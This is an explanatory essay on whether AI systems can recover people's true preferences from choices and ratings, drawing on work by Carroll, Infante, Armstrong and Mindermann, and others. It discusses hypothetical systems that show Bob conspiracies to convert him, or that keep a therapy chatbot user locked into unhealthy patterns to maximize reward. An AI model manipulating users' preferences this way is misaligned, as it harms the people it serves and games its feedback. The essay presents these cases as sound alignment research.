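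Over two steps, showing Bob conspiracies both times earns a real-time reward of −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, conspiracies earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and doing nothing earns 30. A system that maximizes real-time reward over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob, and its gain over doing nothing grows by 90 points with each further step.

| Whose scores count over three steps | Do nothing | Show conspiracies every time |
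|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Natural Bob's throughout | 30 | −300 |
| Converted Bob's throughout | −300 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues assume that developers already know all the reward functions, but different rows of the table still support different actions. Measuring Bob's preferences more accurately would improve the numbers, but developers would still have to choose a row. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also concludes from the model that there is no single answer to what an AI system should do for a person until someone decides which of her changing preferences count.

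The same numbers also fit a case that most people would judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she scores the nudge −100. Once energized, she scores it 100 and approves of nudges even for times when she is tired. Some people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so the scores alone can't distinguish a change for the worse from a change for the better.

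The Bob example is weaker evidence for the second view than it seems, because a conspiracy theorist is largely someone with false beliefs. A defender of the first view could say that correcting those beliefs would bring natural Bob back. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should not generally count as a change of reward function. They leave this point open in their model because they think it is very hard to separate preferences from everything else that affects people's feedback.

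Their would-be poet is harder to explain away. Derek, whom they adapt from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. A system that maximizes initial reward would make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. It could do this even if it measured his present preference perfectly, and he need not hold any false belief, since he never expected poetry to make him happy. He could also have imagined perfectly well how much he would mind and still have wanted to be a poet, whereas the diner may have failed to imagine the shed.

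Optimizing for initial reward can also stop people from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose developers learn Bob's reward function when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The best policy by that function is to keep showing him conspiracies and, if he drifts back to his natural state, to convert him again despite his objections. In a more realistic example, developers fit a therapy chatbot to Charlie's preferences at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he may repeat what he said before.

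Filtering noise and bias out of Charlie's feedback would not prevent this, since he sincerely endorses the patterns at the time. Carroll and colleagues offer these invented cases as proof that such failures are possible, but the cases don't show how often real systems lock people in.

### Ideal states that nobody reaches

Developers could instead score everything by the one cognitive state they consider right. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward and include two kinds of proposal under it. One removes cognitive biases from people's feedback, as Evans and colleagues tried to do. The other includes coherent extrapolated volition and the philosopher Roderick Firth's all-knowing ideal observer. They say that only the second kind refers to an unreachable ideal cognitive state, meaning that nothing the system did could put the person in it. Developers can try to correct the biased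 feedback they collect, but an all-knowing version of the diner can't give them any.

This separation gives the second view less support than it might seem to. The separation concerns the evidence developers can get, and methods that use different evidence can still have the same target. Elsewhere in the paper, Carroll and colleagues describe two routes to a person's "true reward function", if she has one. Developers could model her biases well enough to infer it from her ordinary feedback, or they could put her in conditions where her feedback would express it directly. Carroll and colleagues doubt that either route is practical, because they think nobody can specify human biases fully enough for the first and people can't reach the conditions the second requires.

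An idealized preference need not be so remote, though. The diner might reach hers after a month of thought and conversation, without knowing everything.

### Choices made after reflection

People also make choices after they reflect. If a system learned only from the orders the diner placed after her month of reading and talking, the same formula and error model would converge on −0.8. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that, under some simplifying assumptions, the reward function developers learn belongs to whichever cognitive state the feedback came from. Where those assumptions fail, developers will almost certainly get a mixture of several states, and perhaps of several people. The preferences they recover therefore depend on which choices they collect, and the statistical method doesn't limit them to choices made without much thought. Some AI training methods already have people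 deliberate before they judge.

This is a good objection to the claim that error correction can only recover unreflective preferences, but a small change to the second view can accommodate it. Error correction recovers the preferences a person had when she made the choices. If she had already reflected well, her actual and idealized preferences may by then be the same. The month of reflection still led her to prefer lentils, and the filter only measured the result. The same filter applied to her earlier orders would still give chicken a lead of 1.

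A more ambitious reply uses other people's reflection. Carroll and colleagues sketch how developers might learn a separate reward function for each cognitive state from people in that state, then use records of people over time to learn how one state leads to another. If a thousand diners with her present values had spent a month thinking about poultry sheds, a modeller could predict what she would want after doing the same, without asking her to do it. He would then have estimated an idealized preference from choices, though the choices would be other people's.

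This works only if the modeller can tell which cognitive state each person is in, and if people in the same state tend to change in the same ways. Both assumptions are strong. He is also adding a forecast of value change to the error model, which is different from removing more error. And he still has to choose whose records to learn from. Diners who spent the month with an animal welfare campaigner and diners who spent it with a poultry farmer may all say that they have reflected, but the two groups may give him different leads however carefully he filters their later orders.

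## The view that there is often no prior preference to recover

The first two views differ on what reflection adds, but both assume that the diner already favoured chicken by some amount before she opened the menu. On the third view, there is often no such preference, because people construct many of their preferences while choosing. Removing the situation's influence may then leave no definite preference to recover.

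The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue for this view in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They focus on choices that change for reasons unrelated to the person's interests. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the choosers' median valuation was $3.12 and the sellers' was $7.12. Few people would defend this difference, but that doesn't settle whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. The prices of the energy tariffs showed which choices were mistakes, but there is no such outside measure for the mug.

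### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who goes to a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently and would even pay slightly more for it. The manager has read *Nudge* and wants to arrange the food to suit the preferences Joe would have if he reasoned without error. To do this, she needs to know what he would choose if he met Thaler and Sunstein's standard for a good decision. Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, SuperReasoner. They ask whether the position of the cake would still affect him.

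SuperReasoner's choices could depend on how the food is displayed, even though he reasons perfectly. He knows exactly what cake does to his health and how much he would enjoy it, and he knows that its place on the counter changes neither. But he still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that a formula for this must exist. Suppose there isn't one, and he cannot conclude that either option is better overall. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is in front. If he takes it, he has not overlooked a fact or made a bad inference. Nor has he lost control of himself, since he never concluded that he should take the other option.

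A defender could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, a requirement economists call completeness. Infante and colleagues answer that SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking when his reasons don't determine one. The manager may have no way to find out which ranking he would invent, and it would be strange to say that Joe had that ranking all along.

This answer is convincing, but it applies only where reasons don't settle the choice. If Joe had diabetes and cared above all about staying well, SuperReasoner would pick the fruit wherever it was displayed. The example shows that perfect reasoning need not produce a context-independent preference. This undermines a general method for finding such preferences, but not every attempt to find one.

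The difficulty is easy to miss in the standard choice model because the model always returns a number. Suppose that, with β at 1, Joe takes the cake 90% of the time when it is in front and 14% of the time when the fruit is in front. The cake leads by about 2.2 points in the first display and trails by about 1.8 in the second. A modeller who treats position as a bias of equal size in both directions will conclude that it adds 2 points and that Joe prefers cake by 0.2. In the dinner example, chicken led whichever dish came first, so the exact correction made little difference. Here, the result depends on giving the two displays equal weight. The modeller could try setting the cake and fruit side by side, but something else would then catch Joe's eye, such as the colour of the icing. The 0.2 may not correspond to any judgment Joe has ever made.

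### The inner rational agent and its defenders

Infante and colleagues think economists overlook this because they picture a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell. Inattention gives the inner agent poor information, and weak self-control keeps it from carrying out its decisions. Purification is an attempt to work out what the agent would have done without these faults. They object that, even though no economist takes the inner agent literally, purification assumes people can form consistent, context-independent preferences, and nobody has explained how they do so. Psychologists can explain Joe's behaviour by how the display directs his attention and how attention changes the weight he gives to taste or health. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to that explanation.

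Someone might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that Daniel Kahneman and others distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and mainly helps automatic thinking when it runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself. The evolutionary point is only suggestive, since a later ability can do things that an earlier one cannot, such as long division. But defenders of the inner agent still need to show that reflective thinking can produce such preferences.

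The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that purification needs an inner agent. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) responds to his example of Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, so Joe's purified preference is for fruit. The evidence is Joe's ordinary concerns and regrets, and he can dispute the conclusion.

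Infante and colleagues respond by adding details about Joe. He also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place for spontaneity. When he is hungry and the cake is in view, he weighs all this and chooses cake. Later, in front of the mirror and no longer hungry, he notices his waistline and regrets his choice. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman therefore has to treat Joe at the mirror as a better judge than Joe at the counter. Asking Joe which of them represents his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when he gives it.

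But this response changes the example. If Hausman's Joe always regrets his binges, even when he is next hungry, he is much like the smoker who regrets each cigarette, and there is good evidence that he prefers the fruit. The Joe in the original example sometimes regrets bingeing and sometimes regrets choosing the fruit. Hausman can still identify a preference in the clear cases, but they don't give him a method for the others.

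Hausman also suggests experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues object that researchers often cannot say which presentation is unbiased. For some pairs of options, for example, people tend to choose one but put a higher price on the other when asked to price each separately, and neither procedure is obviously the biased one.

A different defence distinguishes two meanings of "rational". On a procedural account, a preference is rational if the person formed it by reasoning correctly. Purified preferences are then the product of a mental process, and critics can fairly ask where in Joe this process takes place. On a structural account, which philosophers such as John Broome have developed, a person is rational if their attitudes fit together. Someone who intends to catch a train and believes she must leave now to catch it, but does not intend to leave, is irrational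 however she formed these attitudes. Joe's purified preferences would then be the ones he would have if his attitudes fitted together. This is a condition Joe could meet, and the account does not assume that some part of him already meets it.

The structural account answers the charge of bad psychology, but it does not determine whether the manager should put cake or fruit in front. Joe would be consistent if he always preferred cake, always preferred fruit, or never minded which he got. His other attitudes may exclude some of these, as they do for the Joe who regrets every binge. Where they don't, several sets of preferences are equally coherent, and the manager would have to choose one for him.

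### What an economist has to give up

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev set out the underlying conflict in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*. They separate behavioural preferences, which a person's choices show, from normative preferences, which economists use to judge her welfare. They then identify four axioms that different approaches accept or reject. Roughly, these are:

- **Normative individualism:** a person's own preferences set the standard for her welfare.
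- **Behavioural context-independence:** the preferences in her choices do not vary with context.
- **Normative context-independence:** the preferences that economists use to judge her welfare do not vary with context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** economists should respect her choices as the guide to what is good for her.

An economist who thinks people choose consistently can accept all four. But Joe's choices vary with the display, so behavioural context-independence does not hold for him. If his choices determine his normative preferences, those preferences must vary with the display too. The economist therefore has to give up either consumer sovereignty or normative context-independence. Purification keeps normative context-independence and overrules some of Joe's choices. Sugden prefers to respect people's choices without looking for consistent preferences behind them, and he thinks citizens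 who know that context sways them might still want this.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that once behaviour depends on context, it is hard to justify assuming that normative preferences are independent of it. They call this an impossibility result, but conclude more cautiously that it "might be impossible" to find a general strategy for inferring normative preferences from incoherent behaviour. An economist can still defend the assumption in particular cases, such as the energy tariffs.

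Choices between gambles are harder. In the economist Maurice Allais's puzzle, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million, and many take the chance at the larger prize. The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options, so choosing the certain money first and the larger prize second violates the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

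The method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for the unconscious patient would attribute such choices to a distortion in how people handle probabilities. Infante and colleagues question whether these people have made a mistake. The experimenter has told them the probabilities, which they could presumably repeat correctly, so they hold no false beliefs even though they choose as if they did. The statistician Leonard Savage at first made the same choices as most people. After describing the gambles to himself in another way, he reversed the second choice and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues agree that he found preferences he could accept, but see no reason to think that his was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Experimenters have since tested whether other people revise such choices.

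Infante and colleagues would still let the doctor use the corrected model. They call this regularization, meaning that she tidies the data to fit the model she needs. Similarly, an economist who maps unemployment must assign one address to a person with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. The doctor has to choose some treatment, and a tidy model may be the best she has, but she shouldn't claim that the patient had the preferences in the model all along.

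### Ratings that may not express preferences

People who rate AI outputs also give answers that change for no apparent reason. Ghafouri and colleagues connect this with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many of them seem to have answered without a stable opinion. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

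Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. They sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | What the rating reflects | Example of one person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
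| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever seemed important | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, here one that has not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | 1 |

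Ghafouri and colleagues selected only inconsistent ratings, so the table does not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. They also had to infer what lay behind each rating from the content being rated. If they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about a greeting, they took large swings in its ratings as a sign that no preference existed. They classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes, but their method made that result likely. They acknowledge that a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same ratings as a non-attitude.

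It is also hard to tell a weak preference from no preference by repeating a question. If a person picks A with probability p each time, the chance that she gives the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)². With no preference, this is 50%. The diner has a definite preference for chicken and orders it 73% of the time, but her chance of repeating herself is only about 61%, so it would take many repetitions to distinguish her from someone who doesn't care. Someone whose preferred option has a 3-point lead would repeat herself about 91% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to treat choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference.

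They also tested the effect of wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They used three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to make the same request in different words. In 281 comparisons of one person's ratings for a pair, 71% differed by no more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the reactor requests 100 and 0, but 58% of people rated them within 15 points of each other. Wording apparently swayed some people a great deal, while most had a fairly stable judgment. However, some raters may have seen a real difference between the paired prompts.

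### What filtering inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall results. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering these raters out reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. In a simulation with five raters at a time, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, reversed the majority's judgment on 17 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

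They also say that filtering shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100, but that figure is the gap between the less consistent half of raters and the more consistent half, which judged prompts more harmful. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. That is still a substantial shift in one direction, so it would be a mistake to treat inconsistency as noise that averages out.

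But their measure of inconsistency compares a person's ratings of different prompts, not her repeated ratings of the same one. It divides the spread of her ratings across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the spread across random sets of prompts she rated. Suppose one rater gives a harmless privacy question 10 and a request to stalk someone 95, while another gives almost everything about privacy 80. The first will tend to look less consistent, although she may have read the prompts more carefully. Filtering could therefore remove people who draw distinctions along with people who answer at random. If so, some of the reversed majorities reflect a change in whose values count, which is close to Conitzer and colleagues' worry about inconvenient feedback.

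The same measure also gives some evidence against the broadest version of the third view. A ratio of 1 would mean that a person's ratings on a theme varied as much as her ratings of randomly grouped prompts. The raters' average ratio was clearly below 1, so their ratings had some structure, whatever its source.

### Defending an answer one did not give

A person might also fail to notice when someone else replaces her answer. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original experiment, participants chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly switched some of the photographs before asking for reasons. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

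In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu adapted this to AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better chatbot reply in 20 pairs. After some choices, a new page showed the reply they had supposedly picked and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. It did not show the other reply or indicate whether the supposed pick had been A or B.

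Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant saw a different reply that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

That participant is not typical, because only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped reply. Another 34.5% drew on the reply the person had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. In the remaining 9%, people detected the swap. Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking, so the exact shares are uncertain. But about a third of the time, people seem to have remembered something about why they had made their choice. They may have missed the swap because they trusted the page or didn't read it closely.

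The swap also came after the choice, and Wu did not ask people to compare the same pairs again. The experiment therefore shows that people are poor at checking a record of their choices, but not that the choices were arbitrary. Someone who slightly preferred one of two similar replies could easily miss the swap, but would probably notice it if the replies were very different.

Earlier experiments that Wu cites give the third view better support. When experimenters misled people about which faces they had chosen, the false choices influenced what they chose later. Reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. In these cases, the supposed record of people's preferences helped to create new ones. But people noticed between a third and a half of the switches in a survey of moral and political attitudes, compared with 13% for faces. This fits the idea that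 people have firmer preferences about some things than others, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

A person can also have no preference between two options but clearly prefer either to a third. Joe may have no settled view on cake or fruit but strongly prefer either to going hungry. A rater who scores polite greetings at random may reliably object to insults. Someone who answers differently a month later, as people sometimes do when asked again who should receive a kidney, may have changed her mind rather than lacked a preference. Developers would need to test for stability question by question, since unstable answers on one subject don't show that a person has no preferences on another.

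Stable answers also need careful interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can answer consistently while judging something other than what the developers intended. They expect genuine preferences to last, survive changes of wording, predict behaviour and fit with related attitudes. The man who dislikes dogs because of a childhood bite could pass all these tests. His dislike is a real preference that a modeller could recover, but he may never have reflected on it.

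## Whether choices alone can separate an error from a value

The man who avoids dogs may dislike them, or he may be repeating an error that began with one bite. He would avoid dogs either way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation, like the table Christiano imagined, does not determine which of her actions are mistakes.

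### One set of orders, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the causes of a person's behaviour into her reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns a reward function into actions and includes all of her skill, bias and carelessness. Her full pattern of behaviour is her policy, π. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help.

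Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given the right planner. The proof is one line long, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. For example, no order the diner places could contradict the absurd claim that she wants above all to eat her napkin, but is so bad at getting what she wants that she orders chicken or lentils instead.

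They then describe three degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour. Suppose the diner has ordered chicken on 73 evenings and lentils on 27. The last row of the table gives the ordinary explanation for comparison.

| Planner | Reward function | What a system maximizing this reward would order |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she orders, 0 for the other dish | The dish she would have ordered |
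| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for whatever she orders, 0 for the other dish | The dish she would not have ordered |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Either dish |
| Rational except for 27 slips | Chicken 1 point above lentils | Chicken every night |

If she is fully rational, she wanted lentils on exactly the 27 evenings when she ordered them and has never made a mistake. If she is anti-rational, she has ordered the wrong dish every time. If she is indifferent, her orders have nothing to do with what she wants. All four explanations fit the same 100 orders, but a system would serve her very different dinners depending on which one it accepted. The system has no safe option either, because whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

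### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the person's behaviour, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. A program for the behaviour alone therefore need not be much longer than one for the simplest pair.
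2. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent diner, they amount to "ignore the reward and do this".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits.

A pair that most people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it also has to specify how much of the behaviour is error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. This is *anchoring*, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgment, and it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how far off each person's price was for each product. It would also reflect the views of whoever drew it up, since people disagree about such things. Americans and Indians, for instance, explained the same behaviour in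 systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. To prove it, they would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would solve most of the original problem.

Even if the conjecture were false, preferring simple explanations could not distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Both parts of a reasonable pair can be reversed, so that the person scores everything in reverse and pursues the lowest score. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. A programmer could invent a language in which the reasonable pair had a very short name, but would first have to know which pair was the reasonable one.

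People's preferences may still be knowable. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The very weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to exclude the anti-rational diner.

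### Weak preferences and careless choices

The standard choice formula has a milder version of the same problem, because choices determine only the product of β and chicken's lead over lentils. The diner's record fits a lead of 1 point with a β of 1, half a point with a β of 2, or 4 points with a β of 0.25. Her choices therefore can't distinguish a weak preference she acts on reliably from a strong one she acts on carelessly. Her record also fits a 1-point lead for lentils with a β of −1, which is the reversed explanation again. Modellers exclude it by requiring β to be positive.

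With that requirement, her choices show which dish she prefers but not how strongly, which matters when a system has to weigh her preference against someone else's. Suppose she shares one dish with a friend who orders lentils 88% of the time when he chooses for himself. If both have a β of 1, he favours lentils by 2 points and she favours chicken by 1, so a system that adds up their scores orders lentils. But their past orders would look the same if she always ordered while talking on the phone, had a β of only 0.25, and favoured chicken by 4 points. The same system would then order chicken.

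The same ambiguity arises when a person's behaviour changes. The diner's chicken orders would fall from 73% to 60% if she learned about the shed. They would fall by the same amount if she had only become more distracted, with her β dropping from 1 to 0.4 and chicken's lead staying the same. A modeller could check whether her other choices had also become more erratic, but he would have to assume that she is equally careless about everything and that her other preferences haven't changed.

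### What happens when the error model is wrong

A modeller who leaves out a bias has to attribute its effects to something else. Steinhardt and Evans illustrated this in a 2017 essay with a woman who has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 point, and the modeller wants to estimate how much she values having it done.

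They fitted two models to her behaviour. The first allowed only for random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that she valued the finished task at less than the 1 point she would lose by doing it, because a rational person would do the task either immediately or never. When she finally did it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed her behaviour over all nine days to a lot of noise. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the bias that Evans and colleagues had used to explain the trips to the donut store, and it never gave a high probability that she valued the task so little.

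Steinhardt and Evans give a reason to doubt that a wrong error model will make bad predictions. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model on which she just enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her real goal could easily do worse if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it.

A person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. His behaviour could therefore reflect a false belief, a slip or a value. An observer could ask him, but would then have to decide how far to trust his answer.

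### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a system could learn people's biases instead of relying on a modeller to list them. They used simulated people so that they would know the right answers. These walkers moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took long detours to avoid it, or were over- or underconfident about where their next step would take them. Each of the six types also had a version that made random errors.

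A neural network learned to imitate the walkers' planning, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then planned the best route according to the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward that route earned.

| What the researchers assumed about the walkers | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| They follow the standard choice formula | 79.7% |
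| They plan in the same way everywhere, and the true rewards are known for 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| They plan in the same way everywhere, and their planning is close to perfect | 86.4% |
| They plan in the same way everywhere | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without a further assumption, the network found a planner and a reward function that worked well together, but the rewards were close to arbitrary. This version gave the worst account of what the walkers wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour better than the others did. After learning from perfect planners, it correctly predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 62% for the version with known rewards.

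Shah and colleagues were cautious about the versions that worked. An exact planning algorithm that ignored bias earned 98.1% with the perfect walkers, while the network with known rewards earned 86.9%. They concluded that the network's imprecision hurt performance more than learning biases helped it. That is true of the walkers who made no random errors, but the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9% across all the types. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, which should reduce the imprecision. But neither better networks nor newer methods that detect bias automatically would remove the need for the assumptions in the table.

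In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah accepted the standard formula as a reasonable default, but pointed out that it tends to treat a mistake people make every time as something they wanted. Filan suggested that researchers can sometimes know a person's rewards in advance. For example, if they pay her in lottery tickets and she follows the standard theory of choice under risk, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to her as one.

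### What uncertain decisions reveal

With suitable assumptions, choices can reveal a lot about values. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating. The doctor should therefore treat whenever q is at least c.

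Only borderline cases help to estimate c, because they show where the doctor's threshold lies. Any doctor would treat a patient who was certainly having a heart attack, and none would treat a patient who certainly wasn't. By Laidlaw and Russell's formula, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence if patients' probabilities of having a heart attack are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

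They prove that this can work even if the doctor is biased, for example if he considers only blood pressure and heart rate. The modeller can still recover c, under some technical conditions, if he can list the ways in which the doctor might be limiting himself. If the modeller knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, he cannot identify c exactly, even with unlimited data.

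A known bias can also help a modeller infer what someone values. *Human irrationality (2021)* gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with two rewards in reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so her moves do not reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which does reveal it. But a modeller who didn't know she was an optimist might conclude that she enjoyed danger.

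Laidlaw and Russell suggest using their method to check whether a doctor applies the same threshold to patients with and without insurance. If he needs stronger evidence before treating the uninsured, the method gives him a higher c for them, as though he minded missing their heart attacks less. He might be appalled to learn this and call it a bias. But he could make the same decisions if he cared about both groups equally and underestimated the risk to uninsured patients. Laidlaw and Russell rule out this explanation by assuming that the doctor minimizes expected cost and that the modeller knows the probabilities the doctor uses.

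### Who decides what counts as an error

Choices can show that something influences a person. If the restaurant reverses its menu and the diner's orders change, the position of the dishes affects what she chooses. Calling this effect an error also assumes that a dish's position is no reason to want it. Hardly anyone would disagree, but this assumption is still a judgment about what should matter to her.

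Other additions to the list of errors are more contentious, and they change which preference the modeller estimates. If the list contains only slips and the effect of menu position, he estimates the diner's actual preference. If he can also correct her belief about the shed, he estimates her informed preference. If he then adds "insufficient sympathy for animals", he could arrive at her idealized preference for lentils and still call this error correction. Her past orders provide no evidence for or against this last addition, or about whether her liking for chicken is a value.

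The same thing can happen when a system learns for itself which errors people make. Suppose developers train Shah and colleagues' network on choices where they already know what the diner wanted. If "wanted" means what she favours by her present values, the network will learn to correct her slips. If it means what she endorsed after a month of reflection, the network will also learn to treat her liking for chicken as a flaw in her planning and correct it.

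Whoever writes the list therefore partly decides whether the result is an actual or an idealized preference, though they can't choose what the shed is like or how she would respond to thinking about it. This is awkward for both views that rely on error correction. Someone who says that it approximates reflection needs a long list, and someone who says that it measures present preferences needs a short one, but the data don't show how long the list should be.

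Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which this problem matters less. Developers label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring that counts as a bias, and add the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. From these, the system learns roughly what preferences, beliefs and biases are. It can then interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and fiction, and use them to classify everything else.

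In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a few examples are not enough because the categories are too tangled. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Hunger raises what someone will pay for a sandwich, and an irrelevant number raises what she will pay for chocolate. Both change how much she values something, but only the second looks like a mistake. Racial bias and hindsight bias seem quite different from anchoring and from each other, so the examples might not point to a single category. The psychology papers might not help, since a system would need some idea of what a preference is before it could learn from them. Armstrong adds that greater intelligence would not solve this if the categories are poorly defined.

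The optimistic scenario seems more realistic now than in 2020, because language models have since learned from much of this literature and can discuss biases fluently. For energy tariffs, menu positions and the Linda problem, a few labels may well be enough, and whoever writes them has little room to impose their own values. But the cases that matter most here are those where people would disagree about the labels, such as a strong dislike of losses or a failure to imagine the shed. A system trained on human writing would learn these disagreements too.

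Evidence other than choices could reduce the number of labels. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences underlie both, any difference must come from bias. The comparison could identify many failures of self-control, but approval is also biased, as Joe's changing opinions at the mirror and the counter suggest.

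Developers might also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to stay in the game. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same decision in both cases, but by different steps. An observer who could read those steps, and who correctly understood what each one represented, could tell which she wants, but nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

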